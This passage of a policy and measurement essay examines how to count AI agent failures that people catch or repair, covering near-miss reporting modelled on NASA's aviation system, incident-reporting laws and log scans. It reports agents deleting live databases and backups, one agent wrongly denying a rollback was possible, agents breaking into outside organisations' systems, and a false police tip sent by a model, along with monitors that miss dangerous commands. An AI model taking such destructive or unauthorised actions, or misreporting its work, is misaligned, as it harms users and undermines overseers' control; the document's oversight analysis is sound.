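The result doesn't establish that AI made them less skilled. Although the centres assigned AI by date, the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and the patients differed. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra workload might explain the fall.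 Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

Another of the study's figures leaves room for doubt. With the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. If the tool helps, and the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues think the tool made up part of a loss it had caused. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, could have lowered detection rates both with and without the tool. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it doesn't settle the question.

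Evidence about programmers is thinner. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which learners who delegated their coding to AI scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who asked it about concepts did better. Neither study measured whether people rescued a failed agent. Loss of skill could plausibly lower the rescue rate over time, but nobody has shown that it has.

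### What could strengthen rescue

Better tools can raise the rescue rate even if people become less attentive. Suppose people stop a share s of failures before they take effect and reverse a share q of the rest. The unrescued share is then

1 − r = (1 − s) × (1 − q)

If reviewers tire and s falls from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's test, unrescued failures rise by about 14%, because 0.95 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.14. If better backups raise q from 90% to 95%, unrescued failures fall by half. Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes and Grigorev's nightly test of his backups are both ways to raise q. They work even if nobody spots a bad command among dozens of harmless ones, but they can't recall a sent email or a leaked password.

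Automatic checks can also stop failures before they reach a person. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that runs alongside a coding agent, detects when the agent has departed from its instructions and gives it corrected ones. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to approve everything doesn't work, but noted that 11% would still get through.

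Of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed, the testers had refused only six, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. This is only one test, but it suggests that a company can't estimate the value of human review by multiplying the average miss rates of people and software.

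### Decisions that need the failure rate

The harm rate is enough for some purposes. A government measuring the damage agents did last year should count actual losses, including temporary ones. An insurer renewing a policy for a company whose agents, staff and backups have stayed the same can mostly rely on past claims, if there are enough of them. For a company deciding whether an agent is worth keeping as it is, the harm that rescues don't prevent and the staff time they take matter more than the number of slips.

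A company needs to know an agent's failure rate before it changes how people catch the failures. It might want to remove an approval step, have one person supervise twice as many agents, or let an agent take actions that can't be undone. Past harm is a poor guide to the risk of these changes because it reflects protection that they would weaken or remove. The company needs to know how often the agent fails, how serious those failures could be, and which ones people have been catching, both to judge the change and to decide how many people to assign to rescues.

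Buyers also need failure counts to compare agents. An agent that fails often may still have a low harm rate if the vendor's customers have careful staff and good backups. A buyer with one developer and no tested backup would not have the same protection. The buyer should ask for failure rates on similar tasks, then estimate separately how many of those failures its own staff could catch or reverse.

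## Would near-miss reporting bring rescued failures to light?

Companies and regulators could learn about some rescued failures by asking people to report them. An American aviation system has collected confidential reports of close calls since 1976. It has uncovered many hazards, but it can't measure how common they are. Current AI laws rarely require a company to report an agent's failure if someone prevented or fully reversed the harm.

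### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, D.C. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, another airline's crew had earlier narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines. During the crash investigation, the government and the industry agreed that the country needed a way to report near misses.

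The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) started in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it. Pilots therefore report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, legislation named NASA as the recipient of the reports, which helped build trust.

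Anyone can file a report. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* lists pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and drone operators among those who do. They can report their own mistakes and events they only observed.

NASA's staff first screen each report. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, they refer crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's identity still attached. They also pass on urgent hazards, but only after removing identifying details. Analysts remove names of people and companies, and any other identifying details, from the remaining reports. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Aviation Safety Reporting System* adds that staff detach the part of the form with the reporter's contact details and send it back.

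People who file reports also get some legal protection. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions, such as reports about crimes. According to AVweb's *ASRS*, someone who files within 10 days can gain immunity from FAA penalties for certain violations. This gives people a selfish reason to report, which the operators at the Dutch chemical plant and the nurses in Nanchong didn't have.

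The anonymous reports go into a public database, and NASA sends alerts about important hazards to the airlines, airports, manufacturers and others who can fix them. By the time it had collected 1.4 million reports, NASA had issued more than 6,000 alerts, about one for every 230 reports, and had never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports has since passed two million.

A similar scheme for AI agents might have helped PocketOS. Eleven days before the deletion, another Railway customer had posted about deleting the wrong volume with the same API command. That single report was enough to reveal the hazard. An analyst who read it could have warned other customers and asked Railway to delay deletions, though Railway might not have acted in time.

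### Why reports can't give a frequency

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, so nobody knows what share of rescued failures enters the record (b in the recording formula), and that share probably varies by type of failure.

Suppose a reporting scheme for AI agents receives 40 reports of deleted folders and 20 of emails sent to the wrong person. If people report 1% of the deletions and 0.1% of the emails, there were 4,000 deletions and 20,000 misdirected emails, so the emails were five times as common despite producing half as many reports. Report counts can also mislead when comparing years, since a newsletter article about misdirected emails could double the reports without any change in the agents.

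Immunity may also cause violations to be overrepresented in the database, because a pilot who has broken a rule has more to gain from filing than one who noticed a confusing chart. This doesn't matter much when NASA is looking for hazards. A NASA briefing (2017) describes ASRS as a system for learning, detecting sometimes weak signals and generating hypotheses, and says it is not a system for enforcement or a "Big Data" reporting system.

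Some kinds of events are almost always reported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. But a bird strike can leave a dent or a carcass that more than one person may find, while a restored folder leaves much less evidence. An analyst also can't tell from the reports alone whether they capture 91% of events or 9%.

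### Must anyone report a rescued failure?

Four legal provisions in the European Union, California and New York require some AI companies to report incidents. They differ in whom they bind, but none generally covers a failure that people fully rescued.

| Provision | Who must report | To whom, and how quickly | Start date | Covers a fully rescued failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | 2 August 2025 | Generally no |
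| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities, promptly | Originally 2 August 2026; main high-risk rules now postponed | Generally no |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | Only some cases of deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Only some cases of deception |

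Both EU articles concern a "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition, under which an AI system's malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss does not meet this definition because it leads to none of these results.

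A recovered loss is harder to classify. If an agent shut down part of a power grid and engineers restarted it two days later, the disruption itself would seem to fall outside the definition, however serious it was, because it was not "irreversible". The company would still have to report any deaths the outage caused. It is also unclear whether losing a database for a day counts as serious harm to property, and DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission published draft guidance in 2025 to clarify them.

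It is also unclear when Article 73 will have practical effect. In July 2026, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its original date may still stand. But the postponed sections include the test for which systems are high-risk, and Article 73 will probably have little effect until that test applies.

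Even then, Article 73 wouldn't cover most office agents. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. A coding agent that maintains booking software for car rental companies wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four categories, three of which require harm. Two cover death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the third covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the possibility that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

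The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. It excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. If a model falsified its activity logs to hide dangerous behaviour and an engineer caught it in time to prevent any harm, the developer might still have to report the incident. An agent that deleted the wrong folder by mistake wouldn't qualify.

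California's legislators knew they were leaving out near misses. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments made in response to opponents. One narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York adopted the same categories in the final version of its law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026.

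A case from July 2026 shows how high the reporting threshold is. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. According to Mission Local, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services said at an August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This wasn't even a complete rescue, because Hugging Face suffered an intrusion and had to stop it.

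Lawyers could still argue about the fourth category. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI hadn't designed the evaluation to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, but they doubt that the incident met the other conditions, especially the one about catastrophic risk.

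OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required it to do so.

None of the three laws would have required a report about PocketOS. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Under the state laws, any duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic, which trained the model, and not on PocketOS or Railway. A developer's duty also depends on what it knows. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. If nobody tells Anthropic about a deletion that a customer repaired, Anthropic has nothing to report, even under a law that covers near misses.

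### Proposals to collect more

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its own models. Sufficiently serious near misses would get an independent investigation, and developers would have to plan fixes, show that they had made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Sharing lessons addresses the problem that led to ASRS, when one airline learned of a danger and the others didn't.

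Arnold and Llerena suggest a different test, which would require a report when an event is likely to change what governments or the public understand about AI risks, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a weakness in a company's safety practices. This would include many rescued failures, since the lesson from a near miss doesn't depend on whether anyone got hurt. But many others would go unreported because they repeat familiar mistakes, such as wrongly deleting a folder, and add little to what is already known. A scheme that followed this test would therefore be good at finding new hazards but would undercount familiar ones.

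Some companies want stronger rules too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI called for stronger rules on 21 August.

Most of these proposals concern the companies that train the most powerful models, but users, colleagues and hosting companies more often see office rescues. Wei and Heim recommend wide coverage when information is scattered like this. They point out that the FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, and that American authorities receive reports about pesticides from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and others.

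Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make a similar case to New York's policymakers on behalf of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to an agent's risk, and would instead consider how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it has. The rules could then cover a small model with permission to delete a live database.

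Matias and Zhang also want reporting duties to extend along the supply chain, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model and its developer may never see how people use it. After a rescued deletion, reports could come from the company that built the agent, the business that used it and the host that recovered the data. Three reports of one event would create duplicates, but they could also fill gaps. The host, for example, may know how it restored the data but not that an agent deleted it.

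A report is much more useful if someone can check it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify three kinds of information that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They separate what belongs in the report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

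In the invented case of the deleted contracts folder, the activity log could show whether the agent misread "old drafts" or looked in the wrong place. Information about the agent's tools could show that it had permission to delete anything on the shared drive, more access than the task required. System documentation might show that the developer had told the agent to finish tasks without asking questions. A colleague who restored the folder wouldn't know any of this.

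Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event that causes harm, but they say investigators can also apply their framework to hazards. The data would need to exist before anyone decides that a near miss is worth investigating. GovAI therefore wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to trace an action to the agent that took it.

GovAI also proposes trying out *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of what they report, to encourage early and candid reports. Wei and Heim explain that this may require separate systems for learning and accountability, because learning works best when people can admit mistakes without punishment, but accountability requires being able to punish them. They found few systems with both goals in the industries they reviewed.

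Rescued failures are probably best handled by two reporting schemes, a mandatory one for developers' most serious near misses and a voluntary one for everyone else. The mandatory scheme could support investigations and penalties. The voluntary one could work like ASRS, with reports going to a body that can't punish the reporter.

### Objections to near-miss reporting

There could be too many reports to investigate individually. At the 0.2% failure rate in the earlier invented example, a billion runs would produce two million failures, about as many as the reports NASA has collected in fifty years. Careless reports written only to satisfy a rule would also make the serious ones harder to find.

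Several proposals would reduce the burden of reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic rather than immediate reports for most events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. If a quick report would interfere with the response to an incident, a company could send a short notice and add details later. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents governments should escalate to international coordination. A national scheme could sort its reports similarly, so that staff focus on the few that need attention.

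Another way to limit trivial reports is to ask only about failures that could have caused serious harm. This would exclude nearly all the corrections developers make during a coding session. But people would have to judge what might have happened, and they could reasonably disagree about whether a deleted folder was serious. The limit would also exclude many of the quick, easy rescues that existing records miss. A company that wants to know about those would do better to ask a small sample of its staff to keep a diary for a few weeks, as the Dutch operators did.

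Legal exposure is a harder problem. A company that writes "our agent nearly deleted every customer's records" creates evidence that a customer, regulator or shareholder might later use against it. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but the exemption doesn't protect a company from the agency that receives the report or from a lawsuit by someone who learns of the event another way.

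The aviation scheme works partly because the FAA, which promises pilots immunity, is also the agency that would otherwise penalise them. An AI company may face regulators in several countries as well as its own customers, and no single agency can promise immunity from all of them. A safe harbour could also protect a company that keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it. ASRS reduces this risk by referring crimes and accidents to the authorities. An AI scheme could similarly deny protection for serious harm or for a known failure that the company had ignored.

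People may also fear being blamed for what they report. Anonymity helps, but removing details can make an AI report much less useful. NASA removes company names, and a warning about a confusing runway sign is still clear without them. But nobody can tell which product to fix from a report that an unnamed agent deleted the wrong files. The scheme could remove the names of the user and employer but keep the agent's name and version. Vendors might object, with some reason, because a popular product could collect the most reports just by having the most users.

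Protection from blame won't be enough on its own. The Dutch operators had it and would still have reported only 9% of their recovered errors. Matias and Zhang, who think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, recommend infrastructure that makes reports easier to file. For a worker who has just restored a folder in five minutes, a twenty-minute form is probably a bigger deterrent than the threat of a fine.

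A successful scheme could make agents look more dangerous. In the earlier invented example, the record held 50 unrescued failures and 19 rescued ones, because people recorded only 1% of the 1,900 rescues. If a new scheme raised that share to 10%, the record would hold 190 rescued failures and the total would rise from 69 to 240. An observer could easily think that the agents were failing about three and a half times as often, although their failure rate had not changed.

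Arnold and Llerena see a version of this problem in voluntary disclosure, where the companies that share the most attract more scrutiny than those that say little. Requiring every company to report would reduce the unfairness, though some would still look harder for failures than others. Publishing harmful and harmless events separately would also help, as would stating when the reporting rules changed. Under these conditions, a jump in near misses with no rise in harm would be less alarming, but it could still mean that the agents had started to fail more often.

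These objections are good reasons not to punish companies or rank products by the number of near misses they report, but weaker reasons not to collect the reports. An organisation can fix an access token that has too many permissions without knowing how many others like it exist.

### A short report form

A form for reporting rescued failures needs only six questions. The table shows how people might answer them for the invented contracts folder and the real deletion at DataTalks.Club.

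| Question | Contracts folder | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Deleted the folder of current client contracts when asked to clear old drafts | Ran a command that destroyed the live course platform, its database and its backups |
| Who noticed? | A colleague who couldn't open a contract | Alexey Grigorev, who found the site down |
| Who intervened? | The same colleague | Grigorev and AWS support staff |
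| How long did it take? | Half an hour until everyone could work | About 24 hours until the data returned, including a night of support calls |
| What would probably have happened without the rescue? | Staff would have had to ask clients for copies, and some contracts might have been lost | Permanent loss of older courses' data |
| Was the rescue guaranteed? | No, the laptop copy existed by chance | Partly: a support plan promised a quick answer, but Grigorev didn't know that AWS had kept a copy |

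The form has separate questions for who noticed the failure and who intervened because they are often different people. Crane discovered the deletion at PocketOS, but only Railway could reverse it. If a company knows only who fixed a failure, it might cut the job of the person who would have noticed the next one.

A near-miss report should state both how long the disruption lasted and how many hours people worked on it. At PocketOS, recording only the repair time would have left out most of the work. An estimate is enough, since most people won't have timed themselves.

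People can only guess what would have happened if they hadn't stepped in, so the form should ask for a likely outcome and a brief reason. They shouldn't simply copy the agent's answer. Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, and Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. The agent's software could still fill in the time and the command from its log, so the person would have less to write.

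The last question is useful even if a company receives only a few forms. A manager who reads about the contracts folder can see that the firm had no dependable backup of its contracts, even without knowing how often agents delete folders. The manager can set one up that afternoon so that the next rescue won't depend on a colleague's laptop.

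## Can logs show rescues that nobody reported?

Ordinary records may contain evidence of a rescue that nobody reported. To measure how much such records can add in hospitals, Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events among the same 795 patients at three American hospitals. The first was the staff's voluntary incident reports, and the second was software that looks for complications in the diagnosis codes on each patient's file. For the third, trained reviewers searched the patients' records with the Global Trigger Tool, a list of warning signs such as a dose of naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. Reviewers use these signs only to decide where to read closely, and a doctor then confirms whether the patient came to harm.

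The voluntary reports contained 4 adverse events, the software found 35 and the reviewers found 354. The reports alone missed about 99% of adverse events, and the reports and the software together missed about 90%. Kavanagh and Cormier (2023), in *Viewpoint*, mistakenly say that voluntary reporting missed 90%.

A dose of naloxone is often a sign of a rescue, but the reviewers counted only events that harmed the patient, so the 354 would not include a wrong dose that a nurse spotted before giving it. Medical records also seem to capture near misses less reliably than harm. Kavanagh and Cormier describe a study in which Weingart and colleagues interviewed 228 patients and found that 8% had experienced an adverse event and 4% a near miss. The patients' records mentioned 55% of the adverse events and 31% of the near misses, while the hospital's incident-reporting system contained none of them.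 These percentages are rough because fewer than 30 patients had anything to describe, but they suggest that a search of records would find many more rescues than a reporting system does and still miss more than half of all rescues.

### Traces of a rescue

The same approach could work for agents, because the software that runs an agent usually logs the user's instructions, the agent's commands and their results. Some rescues leave a trace in that log, and others leave one in the records of a backup system, a cloud provider or a support desk.

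| Trace | How a rescue could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted run | Someone stopped the agent before it did damage | The agent was slow, or the user wanted to do the next step |
| Undone change | Someone reversed a harmful edit | Ordinary revision |
| Restored backup | Someone recovered data the agent had deleted | A routine test, a broken disk or a person's own mistake |
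| Revoked credential | Someone cut off an agent that had too much access | Scheduled replacement, or an employee leaving |
| Urgent support ticket | The user couldn't repair the damage alone | A platform outage, or a loss the agent didn't cause |

Undone changes are probably the most common of these traces and the least informative. A developer who asks for a blue button, dislikes it and goes back to the grey one has undone the agent's work, but the agent did what it was told. Restored backups are much rarer, so each one deserves more attention, but Grigorev's test at DataTalks.Club restores one every night whether or not an agent has failed. Support tickets can also be unrelated to agent failures, as some on Railway's forum were.

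A scan can do better by looking for sequences of events. If an agent deletes a folder and someone restores it an hour later, a rescue is much more likely than if only one of those events had happened. But a strict rule about what counts as restoring would miss many informal rescues. In the invented example of the contracts folder, a colleague copied the files from a laptop rather than a backup, so the shared drive's log would show the agent's deletion followed by an ordinary upload. A scan would catch this rescue if it looked for any deleted files that later reappear, rather than only for restored backups.

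Often one company has the record of a failure and another has the record of its repair. The coding agent's log at PocketOS could show the deletion, and Railway's records could show the restoration, but neither would show the weekend that Crane and the rental companies spent rebuilding bookings by hand.

### Interruption and undo rates

Interruptions are easy to count, but the rates in *SWE-chat* and in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, from 3.5% to around 9% of turns, include every time a user stopped the agent, whether it was about to delete a database or was just taking too long. The *SWE-chat* figure for pushback is broader still, because a user can object to an agent's work without stopping it.

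In the project that translated language interpreters into Rust, only six of the 29 interventions (21%) corrected agents that had gone off track. If that share were typical, about four out of five interventions would not indicate a failure. But the figure comes from one small project, and an agent that goes off track isn't necessarily doing anything dangerous.

Interruption counts also leave out repairs people make after the agent has stopped, such as those at PocketOS. A company that treated interruptions as rescued failures would include many cases where people had only changed their minds, and would miss some of its worst incidents.

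The same behaviour also looks rarer when measured per turn than per session. If users interrupt 5% of turns, and interruptions are independent, 64% of sessions with 20 turns will contain at least one. A rate per turn should therefore be converted before it is compared with a failure rate per run.

Undone changes are harder to count because people undo them in different ways. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, has a revert command that by default writes a message naming the change it reverses, and a scan can find those messages in seconds. But a developer who throws away the agent's edits before saving them to the project's history leaves no such message, and someone who rewrites the faulty lines by hand appears to be making a new change. Counting only revert messages would therefore make the undo rate too low, while counting all rewritten lines would largely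 capture ordinary revision.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

The largest published searches for unnoticed agent failures come from Anthropic, which in 2026 searched records of its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs they reviewed. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published the results, and neither had noticed anything.

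Nobody knew about these incidents, so better reporting would not have revealed them. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample's size. A random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs.

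Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter of 2 September whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January. The July scan had never examined this incident because it relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents.

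Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage, because a person reading one per minute would need about 77 working years. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring about severe intrusions, but there could still be any number of less serious failures. The first stage selected transcripts by signs of internet access, and an agent could delete a folder on an office drive without leaving such signs. Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the scan would catch unknown ones. Anthropic already knew what the four looked like, and a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in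 sixteen.

The transcripts came from security research, tests, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start), among other sources. Anthropic doesn't mention customers' use in its list of what it searched. In the four incidents, no user was taking turns with the model and nobody was watching who might have stepped in, which limits what the searches can show about rescue. They show that logs can reveal failures nobody noticed, but not whether logs can reveal failures that somebody noticed and quietly repaired. No company has published a comparable search of its customers' runs.

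### The false police tip

A smaller case came out in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police announced that they had received one of the forms. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* that an AI program had sent the department a fake tip about a homicide on 18 July.

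The spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

This was a near miss, since a false witness statement could have sent detectives after the wrong person, but a spam filter stopped it rather than a human. The filter wasn't looking for AI agents and might not stop the next such tip. The police were unlikely to report the case, because even an officer who opened the spam folder might have taken the message for a prank. Anthropic's log was probably the only record showing that an agent had written it.

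On 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the tip, Anthropic reported that its search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious as the intrusions. The October report doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic considers the actions in that report significantly less severe. But someone who read the September result could easily have assumed that the search had found nothing else worth knowing about.

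### Correcting a scan for its errors

Every scan flags some harmless runs and misses some real failures. Two measurements describe these errors. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real events, and *recall* is the share of real events that the scan flags. With both, an analyst can estimate the true number:

true events = flags × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a company scans a million runs for rescued failures and gets 1,000 flags. If precision is 30%, 300 of the flags are real and 700 are false alarms. If recall is 60%, those 300 are 60% of all the rescued failures, so the total is 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500. The scan missed 200 of them but still produced twice as many flags as there were rescued failures.

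The estimate changes a lot if either measurement is wrong. For the same 1,000 flags:

| | Recall 40% | Recall 60% | Recall 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 20% | 500 | 333 | 250 |
| Precision 30% | 750 | 500 | 375 |
| Precision 40% | 1,000 | 667 | 500 |

Before applying the correction, the company should merge flags that refer to the same event. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation, so counting runs would give twice as many events as counting incidents. The company can use either unit, but it must measure precision and recall in the same unit as the flags.

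The corrected count can also help measure what share of rescued failures people report. If staff had filed reports on 5 of the estimated 500 rescued failures, the recording share b in the recording formula would be 1%.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because a reviewer can check a random sample of flags. If 60 out of 200 are real, precision is 30%, give or take about six percentage points. But reviewers can be wrong. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In the example above, if 450 of the 1,000 flags were real and reviewers wrongly dismissed a third of them, measured precision would be 30% instead of 45%, and the company would estimate 500 events when there were 750.

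People can also see the evidence without realising what it means. Casar notes that, according to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, an internal team observed unauthorised communication by the models in late May but nobody escalated it.

### Estimating recall

Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on events the scan didn't find. The obvious approach is to read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. In the example, there are 200 missed failures in 999,000 such runs, or about one in 5,000. Someone who read 1,000 unflagged runs would have an 82% chance of finding no failures and might conclude that the scan was nearly perfect. To find ten, they would have to read about 50,000 runs on average.

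A company can reduce that work by reading more of the runs in which an agent could have done damage. If a tenth of the unflagged runs contain a command to delete, overwrite or send something, and all the missed failures are among them, reviewers need to read only about 5,000 of those runs to find ten failures. They should still read some of the other runs, in case those contain failures too.

Another method is to plant failures and see how many the scan flags. An engineer could have an agent delete a dummy folder in some test runs, then restore the folder in various ways and run the scan without telling its operators which runs to look for. Planted failures may be too easy to detect, because an engineer will probably think of restoring the folder from a backup but may not think of copying it from a colleague's old laptop.

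Past incidents can also serve as a test, though there are usually too few. Anthropic checked whether its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents from July, and found that the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. With only three incidents, this observed recall of 67% is compatible with a true recall of anything from about 9% to 99%.

The third method is to ask people. Suppose a small group of staff keep diaries for a month, as the Dutch operators did, and record 40 rescued failures. If the scan flagged 12 of them, its recall for that group is about 30%. Weingart and colleagues similarly compared patients' accounts with medical records. In a study by Khan and colleagues, also cited by Kavanagh and Cormier, medical records documented 57% of the errors described by parents of children in hospital. The gap between 31% and 57% shows that a recall figure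 borrowed from elsewhere could be wrong. Diaries also miss failures, and estimating how many are missing from both the diary and the scan requires combining the two lists.

A single recall figure can be badly misleading when people repair failures in different ways. Suppose a scan finds 300 real rescues, 250 in which someone restored a backup and 50 in which someone repaired the damage by hand. If the scan detects 90% of backup restorations but only 10% of manual repairs, the true total is about 278 + 500 = 778, most of them repaired by hand. A company that had tested its scan only on restored backups would divide all 300 by 0.9 and estimate 333.

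Recall is likely to be low for informal rescues, because people make them with whatever is available. Reporting systems also tend to miss these rescues. A company should therefore estimate recall separately for a few kinds of repair, even if each estimate has a wide range.

### Missing logs

A scan can't find failures in runs that weren't logged. If those runs fail as often as the logged ones, the analyst can also divide the estimate by the share of runs logged. With logs for 80% of runs, the estimate of 500 events becomes 625.

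But the unlogged runs may differ from the logged ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking dangerous content in exchanges with about 50,000 contractors. It also stopped the system from recording the exchanges that the filters would have flagged. These were conversations rather than agent runs, and the raw transcripts still existed and could be searched. A similar setting for agents would remove the record of the runs with the weakest protection. Dividing by the share of runs covered would then give too low a figure.

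Companies also delete logs to save money and protect privacy. Anthropic found the January incident in August, the April one in July and the police tip after 72 days. If it had kept transcripts for only 30 days, it would have deleted the records of all three before finding them.

People may also repair the damage somewhere that nobody logs. If a programmer runs an agent on a laptop and restores a file from the recycle bin, their employer will find little record of the repair, and the company that made the agent will find even less. That company's logs may end at the failure, so someone scanning them could count harmful commands but would have to guess whether anyone repaired the damage.

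### Access to private logs

Agents' logs can contain client files, passwords and private messages, so a company may be unable to share them with outside researchers. It can instead run the analysis for them on its own servers. In a research programme at Anthropic, outside partners submitted questions, and Anthropic answered them on its own servers using a tool called Anthropic Insights. The partners received only aggregated results, after legal and manual checks.

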